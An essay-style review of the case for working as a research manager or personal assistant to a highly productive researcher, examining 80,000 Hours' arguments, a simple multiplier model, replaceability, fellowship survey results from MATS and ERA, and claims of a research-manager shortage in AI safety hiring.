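# Research managers and personal assistants who raise the output of key researchers

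## The argument for helping a top researcher, 2012 to 2021

Personal assistants and research managers support research without doing most of it themselves. A personal assistant (also called an "executive assistant" or "PA") takes over correspondence, scheduling, administration and some projects for one person, the principal. A research manager helps researchers choose, plan and finish projects, usually without directing the scientific content, though duties differ between organisations. In August 2020, Arden Koehler included the two jobs as one entry, "Be research manager or a PA for someone doing really valuable work", in *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, a list of fourteen suggestions for people who want to improve the long-term future.

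Koehler worked at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* page. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. In notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours defined its "priority paths" as the roles it most wanted to fill within the problems it ranks highest. An early 80,000 Hours list had ten, including AI safety research, grantmaking and operations management.

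Koehler's list gathered ideas from outside that group. 80,000 Hours asked six advisers which paths were undervalued, including by 80,000 Hours itself, and treated a second mention of a path as a reason to include it. Staff then spent only "a little time" on each idea, as Koehler explained in an earlier version, *Some promising career ideas beyond 80,000 Hours' priority paths* (2020), published on the Effective Altruism Forum that June.

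Koehler argued that some people are extraordinarily productive but lose much of their time to administrative work that others could do, especially if they work at a university. An assistant who takes on that work acts as a "multiplier" on what they produce. Koehler thought that a highly talented assistant could make someone 10% more productive, perhaps more, which amounts to having a tenth of that person's impact. Koehler cited no measurements for this judgement, though people who have done the job have since reported gains. Koehler gave no figure for research managers, who set priorities among an institution's projects and coordinate its research, fundraising and communications. The introduction to the list named research management as an example of a path that typically has less impact than the priority paths for someone who could do equally well in either.

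### The posts of 2012 and 2013

80,000 Hours' *The high impact PA* (July 2012) invited readers to think of a research problem whose solution would help millions of people, such as a cheap vaccine for HIV, and to ask whether they wanted to do the research themselves or only wanted it done. Readers who only wanted it done could look for the best researcher already working on the problem and save that person time, because each hour saved would become an hour of research by the best person in the field. The article suggested organising meetings, shopping and filing taxes for the researcher. An academic in the same field could also take over the researcher's teaching.

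The other half of the case concerned what the reader would give up. Even a qualified person is very unlikely to become the best researcher in the best field, and getting there takes decades, while an assistant can start now. Assistants do give up recognition, since people may not be impressed by someone who did the tax returns of the person who ended ageing. The post named nobody who had tried this, and claimed only that "at least some" of the saved time would go into research if the reader picked the right person.

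Jess Whittlestone took up an obvious complaint in February 2013, in *Bringing it all together* (2013). Someone who loves a field may well find secretarial work in it unsatisfying and a waste of what they know. Whittlestone's answer was management, and most of the material came from one conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked as academic project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre for the study of large questions about humanity's future. Ó hÉigeartaigh had a doctorate in comparative genomics, had discovered a talent for management while running an arts organisation, and had chosen the institute over a postdoctoral position. The work included:

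- keeping track of the institute's research and deciding what came first
- finding grants, writing the applications and negotiating with funders
- running events and managing budgets
- talking to the media and policymakers
- recruiting researchers and keeping up contact with other groups

Whittlestone then gave the example of a manager who looks after ten researchers and raises the output of each by 15%, which adds as much as one and a half extra researchers would. Whittlestone concluded that the manager makes more difference than the researchers themselves, which is true of any one of them but not of the ten together. That July, 80,000 Hours' *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring a high-impact project manager* (2013) used the same reasoning to recruit for a two-year post on systemic risk, telling applicants that their work would raise the impact of every academic on the team.

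### The argument as a formula

Write *V* for the principal's output over some period, *v* for the research that the helper would have produced in the same period, and *g* for the multiplier, meaning the proportion by which the helper raises the principal's output. Helping adds *gV* and going into research adds *v*, so helping wins if

*gV* > *v*.

If a top researcher's output is *V* = 20, the helper's own research would be worth *v* = 1, and help raises the researcher's output by *g* = 0.10, then helping adds 2, while the helper's own research would have added 1. These numbers and the variations below are hypothetical. In general, helping adds more when *V*/*v* exceeds 1/*g*, so an assistant who adds 10% must work for someone more than ten times as productive as the assistant would have been. For somebody who would never have gone into research, *v* is the value of what they would have done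 instead.

The same formula applies to Whittlestone's manager if *V* is the team's combined output. With ten researchers who each produce 1, *gV* is 0.15 × 10, or 1.5. None of them has to be exceptional, which is an advantage over the assistant's case. But a manager who works 40 hours a week has only four hours for each researcher. Claiming that four hours a week can raise a researcher's output by 15% is much bolder than claiming that a full-time assistant can raise it by 10%. It is plausible mainly when one piece of work, such as a large grant, helps everyone at once.

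The percentage of working hours an assistant saves can differ from the percentage rise in research output. Suppose a principal works 50 hours a week and spends 25 of them on research. An assistant who frees 5 hours saves 10% of the working week, but research time rises by 20%, from 25 hours to 30, if the principal spends all 5 on research. If 2 of them go to extra meetings, the rise is 12%. Output may grow by less than research time does, because the thirtieth hour of research in a week is probably less productive than the first. It could also grow by more if the freed hours form an unbroken morning.

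The same example counts against the hour-for-hour exchange of 2012. A full-time assistant would have to free 40 hours a week, but this principal has only 25 non-research hours. Koehler's 10% is a much smaller gain. If output rises in proportion to research time, it requires 2.5 more hours of research a week, or one hour gained for every 16 the assistant works.

### How unequal researchers are, and whether anyone can tell

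With *g* at 0.10, the case depends on whether some principals are more than ten times as productive as their helpers would be as researchers. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) started from an often repeated claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations over a career as the other 90%. Its author thought such differences were really important and often underappreciated, but also often oversold. If the claim compares averages per person, an assistant with *g* = 0.10 adds 0.5 to the output of a principal with *V* = 5, half of what a scientist from the other 90% would produce alone. The argument then works only if the principal is well above the average of the top tenth, the helper is a weak researcher, or the multiplier is larger.

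Some fields outside research have wider gaps. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?*, noted that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value, and that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list over 25 times longer than the median one. Todd made a more modest claim about research in Koehler, Todd and colleagues' November 2020 podcast, *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*. He said that one researcher might write several times more papers than another on the same pay, which falls short of ten times. Biomedical researchers whom 80,000 Hours had interviewed also said that the best people often produce far more than others. Papers and citations are poor measures of value, and the true gap could be a good deal wider than the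 count suggests, but nobody in this exchange showed that it was.

A helper also has to identify the right person in advance. Daniel and Todd treated this as a separate question from how much achievements differ, and it is the question that matters to someone choosing a principal. Established researchers have a record to go by, but the value of helping them depends on their next few years, and a wrong guess would lose most of the benefit. Suppose the chosen principal is equally likely to have *V* = 20 or to be an ordinary researcher with *V* = 1. The expected *V* is 10.5 and a 10% gain on it is 1.05, so helping has almost no advantage over doing one's own research.

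The researcher then decides how to use the saved time. Relieving a researcher of teaching, as suggested in 2012, carries a risk that doing their tax returns does not. As 80,000 Hours acknowledged, some researchers get better at research by having to explain their field to undergraduates. Taking a course away from them frees up hours but may lower the quality of the research they do in that time.

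### Replaceability

The most serious objection is that someone else would have done the helping. Replaceability is the share of a worker's contribution that another person in the same job would have made anyway. In the example with *V* = 20, suppose that the next candidate for the assistant's post would have raised the principal's output by 7%, compared with the helper's 10%. The helper's own contribution is then (0.10 − 0.07) × 20 = 0.6. That is less than the 1 from doing research, so research becomes the better choice.

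Helping has the larger effect again if the helper's own research is equally replaceable. A junior research post also has a next candidate, and if that person would have produced 0.7, the helper adds only 0.3 by taking it. Helping adds 0.6, so the ratio is two to one, as it was at the start. Correcting for replaceability doesn't change the ratio when both jobs are equally replaceable. The objection therefore holds only if assistants and managers are easier to replace than researchers.

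Whittlestone disputed that premise, which many people take for granted, using an argument from Ó hÉigeartaigh about pay. A project manager in academia needs roughly the same skills as one in business, but universities have fixed salary scales and cannot match company pay, so they struggle to attract good people. Someone who cares about the research and will accept academic pay is therefore likely to be more skilled than whoever would otherwise have taken the job. This is a decent argument, but it has two limits. It works only while such people are rare, and each career guide that recommends the job makes them a little less rare. It also applies to researchers. Todd pointed out in the podcast that fixed scales leave the best researchers earning much less than the value of their work, which makes an unusually good researcher hard to replace as well.

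80,000 Hours had itself leaned on replaceability in its early years and came to regret how. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact in a job is typically near zero, and worried that this had put some people off working at high-impact organisations. Its corrected view was that the size of the effect is highly uncertain, for reasons that all bear on assistants:

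- The employer may fail to fill the post. If there is an even chance of that in the example above, the expected alternative falls from 0.07 to 0.035 and the helper's contribution rises from 0.6 to 1.3. A volunteer of the kind imagined in 2012 may have no rival at all, since many top academics had no assistant.
- The best applicant may be much better than the second best. Todd later thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for the top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability removes at most half. Half of 2 is 1, a dead heat with doing one's own research.
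- The person who loses out goes on to do something else, possibly something just as useful.

The practical advice was to ask the employer what they would do if they could not hire you. For an assistant's job, the answer is probably more informative than any general estimate.

### Setting the direction, and the reviews of 2021

Some of a research manager's work is hard to express as a multiplier. Whittlestone's manager also brought new people into the field and decided which projects deserved attention, and a group that drops a poor project for a good one gains something other than speed. A commenter on 80,000 Hours' June 2020 forum post made this point, writing that heads of research can sway the direction of a whole organisation, so it seemed wrong to say they merely "enable" research or to rank their job below research itself. The commenter quoted Whittlestone, who had previously thought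 mostly about making individual researchers more effective but now considered giving a group its strategy and structure more valuable and more neglected. Koehler agreed that this was plausibly the higher-impact kind of research management and promised to clarify the text. The phrase "coordinating and supporting roles" was still in the August version.

In October 2021, 80,000 Hours split the entry into two career reviews. *Research management* (2021) added that managers sometimes help to set an organisation's strategy, usually when they have been researchers themselves, but did not estimate how much they raise anyone's output. *Become an executive assistant for someone doing especially high-impact work* (2021) repeated the 2020 argument almost word for word, including the 10% figure, still without any measurement to support it. 80,000 Hours labelled both reviews "shallow investigation" and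 rated both jobs "sometimes recommended", explaining that they would be the best option for some people whose personal fit was especially good. Of the two, only research management appears among the guides on 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* page in 2026.

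## What assistants and research managers reported, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, 80,000 Hours interviewed Tanya Singh for its podcast about her job as executive assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom already had a full salary, so donors could not buy more of his work, but Singh could free time for it by doing tasks that had taken him hours every week. She estimated very roughly that she saved him an hour a day, according to a commenter on *To PA or not to PA?* (2022) who quoted the interview. That is 5 hours in a five-day week, the same saving that raised research time by up to 20% in the worked example above. Singh also helped to run the institute, and according to 80,000 Hours, each hour she spent on that work freed more than an hour of her colleagues' time.

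Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought that counting freed hours understated the value of this kind of work. She told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, that good operations staff find an organisation's bottlenecks, so that it can do "qualitatively different work" and not only more of the same. Someone who knows how every part of an organisation runs can suggest a way to do a project that would otherwise look impossible.

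For example, pharmacists at a Melbourne hospital where Mac Aulay worked were losing 30% of their time to ad hoc requests for drugs. She used dispensing data to work out which drugs kept running out, rather than taking over the requests herself, and by her own calculation saved the hospital $8 million in expired stock and fines. 80,000 Hours accepted that buying time is only one way for operations staff to help, though Singh found buying time highly motivating. The multiplier *g* does not apply to a project that would not otherwise have existed, because there is no earlier output to raise.

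### Answers from people who had tried it

In September 2020 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether anyone had taken the path that 80,000 Hours described in 2012. The most careful answer came from Matthew van der Merwe, who was research assistant and project manager to the philosopher Toby Ord from 2018 to 2020. Ord was then writing *The Precipice*, a book on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Van der Merwe estimated "very roughly" that he had added 5–25% to the book's impact and freed 10–33% of Ord's time. These estimates were later quoted in the comments on *To PA or not to PA?*

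Ord was already certain to write the book when van der Merwe arrived, so most of the help went into improving the text, making on-time publication more likely, and promoting the book. Ord also gained time, which he spent on his other work. If the two men worked similar hours, Ord gained an hour for every three to ten that van der Merwe worked. The 10% gain in the worked example above required only one hour gained for every sixteen worked.

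Van der Merwe's alternative had been two years of independent projects on the institute's Research Scholars Programme. He reasoned that if the book was going to have an impact of *X* and he could raise that by about 10%, the job was worth 0.1*X*. He expected to need much more than two years to find and finish a project of his own worth a tenth of the canonical book on existential risk. This is the inequality *gV* > *v* applied to one book instead of a career. *V* is easier to judge in this case, because a helper can assess a book already under way better than a researcher's next decade. But van der Merwe did not subtract what the next candidate would have added to the book, so 0.1*X* is an upper bound on his own contribution.

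He learned more than he had expected, and thought that working closely with Ord had advanced his development as a researcher by a few years compared with doing independent research. One drawback was that the job sounded baffling to people outside effective altruism, though it was well regarded within it. His case is better evidence for research assistance than for secretarial work. A respondent who signed as CarolineJ had a job closer to a personal assistant's, though her duties had drifted towards project management. She believed she had saved about 10 hours in some weeks.

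### The estimates of 2022

*To PA or not to PA?*, written partly to recruit assistants, estimates that a good full-time assistant raises a client's productivity by roughly 10–100%, depending on things like how well the client delegates. The estimate is based on its writers' experience working for seven people in effective altruism and keeping seven others to their plans as "accountability partners". They also counted at least 92 requests in four months for help finding an assistant. Most of those clients wanted only about 5 hours a week, so the estimate for full-time help does not apply to them.

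Pay is evidence of assistants' value that depends less on their opinions of their own work. Five publicly advertised full-time posts had an average starting salary of £50,600, and the employers presumably expected to gain at least that much. Part-time clients, who mostly paid with their own money, commonly offered £20–40 an hour, though offers ranged from nothing to £77.

A principal replied in the comments that he and his executive assistant together were worth 110–200% of him alone. That is a multiplier of 0.1 to 1, the same range the assistants gave. He had presumably just read their estimate, so the two should not count as independent. His range was wide because he did not know whether extra work brings increasing or diminishing returns. If an assistant lets him do 20% more in a week, he suspected that the week often becomes more than 20% more valuable, because the most widely read books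 have far more readers than slightly worse ones. But there are only so many podcasts to appear on, and their audiences drop off rapidly.

The time saved was a small part of the benefit for him. He gained more from work that he would not otherwise have had the capacity to do, and from knowing that he would not miss an important email. That lowered his stress and let him concentrate without checking messages every hour. His assistant also advised him on what to turn down.

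He then acknowledged that some of the highest performers he knew had no executive assistant, which counts against his own view. He guessed that extremely productive people gain less from one. If so, *g* falls as *V* rises, and Koehler is wrong to apply the same 10% to the best people in a field. Suppose that a researcher with *V* = 20 gains only 3% from an assistant, while a disorganised one with *V* = 5 gains 30%. The assistant adds 0.6 for the first researcher and 1.5 for the second, so it is better to help the less productive one. Alternatively, some of these high performers may never have tried having an assistant. He also pointed out that hiring one takes time and trouble before it brings any benefit.

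### What research managers do

Most accounts of research management come from fellowships, programmes of roughly two to six months in which junior researchers, or fellows, carry out a supervised project. The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) ran one in Cambridge in 2023, and two of its staff, Tilman Räuker and Gideon Futerman, described how it split supervision between a mentor and a research manager. The mentor, an expert in the subject, discussed the research and commented on the results. The research manager selected the fellow, improved the proposal, helped to find the mentor, and then kept the project moving.

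Managers began by scoping the project. They usually lacked specialist knowledge, so they worked from the fellow's proposal and asked open questions about who should be involved, what success would look like, when the work was due, where the fellow could get help, why the project mattered and how to approach it. They also had the fellow spell out how the research was supposed to reduce a risk. When a project later had to change direction, this made it easier to see which assumption had failed.

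Each week they met to go over obstacles and the previous week's tasks, and agreed goals for the next. Setting goals this often caught bad forecasts early. One example was a plan to use an existing piece of software that turned out not to exist. Managers also read drafts and code, talked about careers and introduced fellows to other researchers. Their estimates of the time this took were:

| Task | Manager's time per fellow |
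|---|---|
| Scoping, mostly before the start | 1–3 hours of meetings and 1–2 hours of reading |
| Weekly meeting | 1 hour a week and 30 minutes of preparation |
| Feedback on work | 0–30 minutes a week, then 1–2 hours on the final version |
| Discussing ideas and careers | 0–60 minutes a week |
| Chance conversations and messages | 0–90 minutes a week |

The weekly items add up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours per fellow. Whittlestone's imagined manager, with ten researchers and a 40-hour week, would have four hours for each. That would be enough for all but the most demanding fellows, but would leave no time for grants or events.

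MATS, a large fellowship programme for AI safety research based in Berkeley and London, developed a similar job out of the optional coaching on planning and productivity it offered its fellows. The coaches did not usually meet mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot. In autumn 2023 a member of staff in London tried compulsory weekly check-ins with all the fellows of one mentor, Ethan Perez. The check-ins covered the project's progress, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed, and any feedback for Perez. Perez then received a weekly report, which he said gave him "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins. MATS made this its main form of support that winter.

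In this arrangement, the manager passes on information that might not otherwise reach the mentor. Mentors help decide whether a fellow may continue in the programme, and sometimes advise grantmakers, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from them. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after learning from a manager that the fellows wanted the change.

Cameron Holmes, a research manager in London in 2025, described the working week in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about 30 minutes and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, such as comments on drafts, notes for mentors and help with job applications. Holmes often managed without deep technical understanding by asking about priorities and doubts. Holmes found pushing back harder but made a conscious effort to do it, because plenty of support with too little criticism early on can lead a fellow into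 uninformative experiments.

Three other managers wrote about the job in a recruiting post for MATS. Jeffrey Heninger found that some fellows wanted to discuss the details of their research, others needed a schedule, and others wanted someone to talk to about the strain of an intensive programme. Avery Griffin tried to find out in half an hour what a fellow was thinking but not saying. Daniel Filan said managers usually have about six fellows. By Holmes's figures, six fellows take about nine hours a week, which leaves most of a manager's time for mentors and MATS's internal projects.

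The title covers a range of jobs even within one organisation. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), an advertisement offering $130,000–180,000 a year in Berkeley, invited candidates with expertise in theory, engineering, management or communication, and mentioned some managers had co-authored the papers they supported. Holmes has since moved to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, where research managers have significantly different duties. Gains reported at MATS may therefore be weak evidence of what a research manager who sets strategy or raises money would achieve.

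### What fellows and mentors reported

MATS surveyed fellows and mentors about the ten-week research phase of its winter 2023–24 programme. Of the 63 fellows, 56 answered the final survey. The totals and averages for mentors imply that 14 or 15 of them answered. MATS asked respondents how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours they had gained, and how large a grant would have been worth as much to them.

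| Self-reported benefit over ten weeks | Fellows: median (mean) | Mentors: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work accomplished | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| Extra productive hours | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |
| Equivalent grant | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |

The medians of 10% match Koehler's 2020 guess, but they do not fit the answers about hours, even though MATS considered the two questions functionally similar. For a fellow who works 40 hours a week for ten weeks, ten more hours is an increase of 2.5%, a quarter of the gain that the median fellow reported. Perhaps managers mostly helped fellows choose better tasks, which would raise output without adding hours. Or perhaps people write down 10% when they think something helped a bit. The survey had no comparison group, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. Every respondent had to imagine the same ten weeks without a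 manager and grade their own output against that. Respondents were also a selected group, since MATS had accepted 15% of applicants, and most were delighted with the programme as a whole, which may have influenced their answers about its parts. MATS has acknowledged elsewhere that a fellow's impact is difficult to evaluate until 3 to 12 months after a programme ends.

Based on the grant figures, fellows and mentors together valued the support at about $184,000. At 2026 Berkeley salaries, one manager cost $25,000–35,000 for ten weeks, so that sum would pay for five to seven managers. The programme needed ten or eleven, with six fellows per manager. On these rough numbers, the participants would not quite have bought the service themselves. This is not strong evidence against it, because managers also do other work for MATS, salaries may have been lower in 2024, and many of the fellows were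 students, who would accept a fairly small grant in place of most things.

MATS also asked whether mentors could have done the managers' work. All the mentors who answered thought they could have provided some of the value, but 57% would probably not have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows believed that their mentor probably or certainly would have stepped in and given better support. These answers suggest that most of the support would have disappeared if nobody had held the manager's job, but they don't show how much better the manager was than the next applicant would have been. The median fellow still called research management a small portion of the programme's value and mentorship a significant one.

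Filan gave a newer, higher figure in the recruiting post for MATS, writing that fellows on average estimate that they get 18% more done because of research management. Across six fellows, that adds up to slightly more than the output of one extra fellow. Filan called it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers could be taken at face value. A few very high estimates can raise an average like this, and one fellow whom Heninger had managed commented under the post that the support had raised their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. Even if the average is accurate, a manager with a doctorate in AI, as Filan has, might have produced more than one average fellow's output as a researcher, though Filan had already decided against a research career.

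Managers seem to matter more when mentors are less involved. After the winter programme, 36 fellows continued their projects in a four-month extension, during which they had less contact with their mentors. MATS concluded from 16 survey responses and 18 later follow-ups that research management had helped more in the extension than in the main programme, and attributed much of the difference to the mentors' reduced role. Some junior fellows benefited less than they could have because they had little experience of being managed and were unsure what to ask for.

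A majority of fellows responded to ERA's anonymous 2023 survey. They generally rated research management highly, praising managers who were proactive, easy to reach and willing to question a plan. Here too, how much fellows valued their manager varied with the mentor's availability. It also varied with the manager's experience in the field and how much support the fellows felt they needed. Räuker and Futerman warned that the more critical fellows may have been less inclined to answer.

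Even so, one fellow felt that the manager was not very invested in the project, and another had a different level of ambition for the work from the manager's. Some fellows objected that the managers were too junior. Räuker and Futerman linked this to a feeling that parts of the programme could have been more professional, with urgent last-minute messages and no standard way to approach possible mentors. ERA's organisers were not sure that more senior people would have wanted the manager's job. At MATS, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested, more mildly, that the manager could have more research experience.

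## How research managers came to be seen as scarce, 2024 to 2026

By 2026, both MATS and 80,000 Hours were telling readers that AI safety organisations struggle to find research managers. Most of the evidence comes from interviews. In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff spoke to 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts, for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and promised them anonymity. That May, yams, Jones and colleagues published the results as *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). They sorted the people whom the field might hire into three types:

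- Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within an established line of research.
- Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers, but their main strength is managing people and projects or communicating.
- Connectors have original ideas that link theory to experiments, and often found organisations to pursue them.

| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
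| Technical safety organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical safety organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

An organisation's need for Amplifiers depended on its size. Organisations with fewer than ten staff were generally short of money, and their founders could usually manage people and projects themselves. As an organisation approached about 20 staff, it needed someone else to manage people, projects and research. That person did not need an Iterator's speed or a Connector's vision, though either might help.

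The table ranks needs but doesn't show how large they are, so an organisation that puts Amplifiers first may want only one. Amplifier is also a much wider category than research manager. It includes communicators, project managers and most people at organisations like MATS, as well as the interviewers who described the shortage.

They thought plenty of people outside AI safety could manage and communicate, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring Amplifiers who had had little contact with the field. But too few of these people were entering the field, and too few technical staff were moving into management. Several growing organisations had also hoped for an Amplifier with strong research judgement. They noticed that people with a strong vision of their own tended to be worse at compromise, so they prioritised collaborative skills and left the vision to their existing leaders.

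### Supervisors and managers

John Teichman of MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. The main constraint this time was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and trust a reference from a respected colleague more than credentials, interviews or publications.

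Teichman also found growing demand for Amplifiers to support research, run projects across several organisations, and turn technical work into action, especially in policy. The follow-up was "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and gave no figure for the growth. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed sound, although the emphasis among them was shifting.

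The shortages of senior scientists and research managers are separate, so an organisation can have enough of one and too few of the other. A senior scientist can tell a junior that an experiment will not answer the question, a judgement that a research manager usually leaves to the mentor.

About 18 months after the 2024 report, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, told the podcast Into AI Safety that mentorship was the main bottleneck in AI safety and that an Amplifier was "a bit different" from someone who leads or mentors research. He also distinguished Amplifiers from operations staff, and complained that effective altruists had for years used "operations" for everything except research. He thought the nearest equivalent to an Amplifier in a software company was a technical programme manager, who may write little code but has to understand what the engineers are doing.

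Other writers have treated the two shortages as one. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring, describes a lack of "senior researchers who could mentor the juniors, e.g., as research managers". The review later counts research managers among the senior research posts and calls them particularly difficult to find, but adds that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. If so, hiring a research manager does not supply the missing scientific supervision, and Teichman's evidence about mentors does not support the claim that managers are scarce.

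Managers might still ease the shortage of mentors by saving them time, but the median mentor in MATS's winter 2023–24 survey gained only 24 minutes a week. If each fellow needs an hour of a mentor's time a week, that is well short of enough to take on another. The mean was more than twice as high, so a few mentors may have saved enough.

### The statement of January 2026

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* said that research management "seems to be a substantial bottleneck". The article summarised a conversation with Kidd and gave two reasons for the shortage. Few people have the interpersonal skills, management experience and some familiarity with AI safety research that the job needs, and people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves rather than manage someone else's.

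The first explanation fits poorly with the same article's remark that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can all make excellent research managers. Many people have these backgrounds. If they can learn enough about the research, the problem is that they don't apply or that employers don't recognise them as suitable.

The second has more support. In 80,000 Hours' review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* (July 2026), one expert said that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates were interested. That expert was talking about people who run events and fellowships, whom the review groups with research managers. 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety* (2026) gives the same reason for unfilled posts in fieldbuilding, the work of recruiting people and creating organisations for the field. Kidd also described a difference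 in status. He said that when members of his team visited an AI safety office and mentioned that they worked in operations, people looked disappointed.

Kidd contributed to many of these statements. He co-wrote the 2024 report, guided and helped to edit the 2025 follow-up, supplied the January 2026 statement and commented on the review of hiring posts. The review's author, who had been around AI safety for four months, warned that everything in it except the section on grantmaking relied heavily on Kidd and MATS. 80,000 Hours said Kidd's views matched what other leaders were telling it, but did not name those leaders. Kidd knows first-hand how hard it is to recruit research managers, but his organisation employs them and benefits when more people want the job. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

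Research managers are less prominent in surveys with a wider set of respondents. In 2025, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd asked 38 leaders in AI safety which people were hardest to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the leaders named chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who know about AI, but not research managers.

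The July 2026 review drew on two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker. Organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and senior programme or people manager. Chiefs of staff are closer to the assistants of 2012 than to research managers. Some sit in on most of an executive's meetings and handle the executive's inbox, though they may also manage staff or run a hiring round. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shortage of senior assistants than of a shortage of research managers.

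### Vacancies, applicants and pay

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by the same author as the hiring review, covers the AI safety and security jobs on 80,000 Hours' board from March 2023 to March 2026. Staff at 80,000 Hours tag each job with the main skills it requires. They tagged 512 postings (14%) with management and 1,571 with research. Only 148 (4%) had both tags, which is about one new posting a week across the field. The UK's AI Security Institute accounted for 24 of the 148.

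Even the count of 148 may include scientists who lead teams as well as managers who coach fellows, because both jobs would have the same two tags. The tags therefore don't separate the two shortages. The board also leaves out jobs that organisations fill privately, and it may list some openings twice. The analysis gives totals for three years but no trend, and a count of vacancies doesn't show whether employers filled them.

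The hiring review expected 2,000–2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If every fellow had a research manager, each manager looked after six fellows at a time, and three-month programmes ran back to back all year, the field would need about 85 to 105 managers for its fellowships. The true number is probably lower, because not every fellowship provides one. In a market this small, a handful of failed searches could give the impression of a general shortage, and a few dozen good candidates could be enough to end one.

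Many people apply for non-research jobs in AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who match candidates to jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post, and others described hundreds. Many applications were poor, and one employer found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in trials. But another routinely saw at least 20 people in a hiring round who looked ready to advance immediately.

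Posts still stayed empty for months. Some employers preferred an empty post to the risk of a bad hire, and one senior candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. A long search can therefore reflect caution as well as a lack of candidates. Most of the 18 professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the problem, so frustrated people are probably overrepresented in the sample.

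That earlier article was based on eight interviews, mostly with organisations in governance and fieldbuilding, and found that the need for "generalists" was uneven. The term covered operations, organisation-building and research management. Some employers had persistent trouble hiring generalists, while the leader of one small research organisation no longer did, having filled its last operations post through a referral. One interviewee thought that a strong project manager without a research background would struggle as a research manager, while another thought such a person could learn the context within weeks. An employer who takes the first view will see far fewer suitable candidates among the same applicants.

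Kidd's figures for operations suggest that employers are choosy. MATS had recently hired 2–3% of its operations applicants, compared with the roughly 7% of applicants it accepts as fellows, and he saw no sign that qualified people were staying away. He gave no equivalent figure for research managers, who mostly come from research, data science, consulting or start-ups. None of the applicant numbers above is specific to research managers either, so there is no direct test of the central claim.

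The evidence on pay is inconclusive. A lasting shortage should push salaries up, but the salary range that MATS advertised in 2026 is a single observation and can't show a trend. Kidd said that the market pays operations staff much less than technical staff and that MATS follows the market. According to 80,000 Hours' July review, salaries at AI safety organisations have risen, though experienced managers may still earn more elsewhere. Research managers may seem scarce partly because few people are willing to do the work for less money and recognition than they could get as researchers.

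### The operations shortage of 2018

80,000 Hours had announced a similar shortage before. *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018) argued that operations management was among the highest-impact jobs in the movement. 80,000 Hours soon discussed the article's mistakes in Wiblin and Harris's podcast episode with Mac Aulay.

80,000 Hours later added a note above the article calling it somewhat out of date. It wrote that more people had become interested in operations, partly because of the article, and that several hiring rounds had succeeded. Fewer jobs were open, competition for them had increased, and organisations seemed to find it easier to hire people from outside effective altruism. By early 2022, staff at 80,000 Hours suspected that the shortage had eased by 2020 and then grown worse again. In 2026, senior operations posts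 were back among the hardest to fill.

The 2018 claim may have been right when it appeared but still a poor guide for someone who spent two years preparing to act on it. The January 2026 statement could become outdated in the same way, since it first went out in a newsletter that now has over 500,000 subscribers. The shortage might ease more slowly this time if research managers do need to know the research, because outsiders would take longer to qualify. Demand could also stay ahead of supply as organisations grow. 80,000 Hours knows of one AI safety nonprofit that plans to go from about 40 staff to about 80 within a year, which would take it well past the size at which organisations start to want Amplifiers.

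### What AI agents change

AI already does part of the work of support staff. At 80,000 Hours, an AI system searches a database of more than 16,000 candidates and produces an initial list for an employer, which a human headhunter then refines. *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* (De Santis, 2026) reported 187 such searches for 79 organisations in one quarter. 80,000 Hours was also looking for up to two more people to run searches, so in this case automation and hiring grew together.

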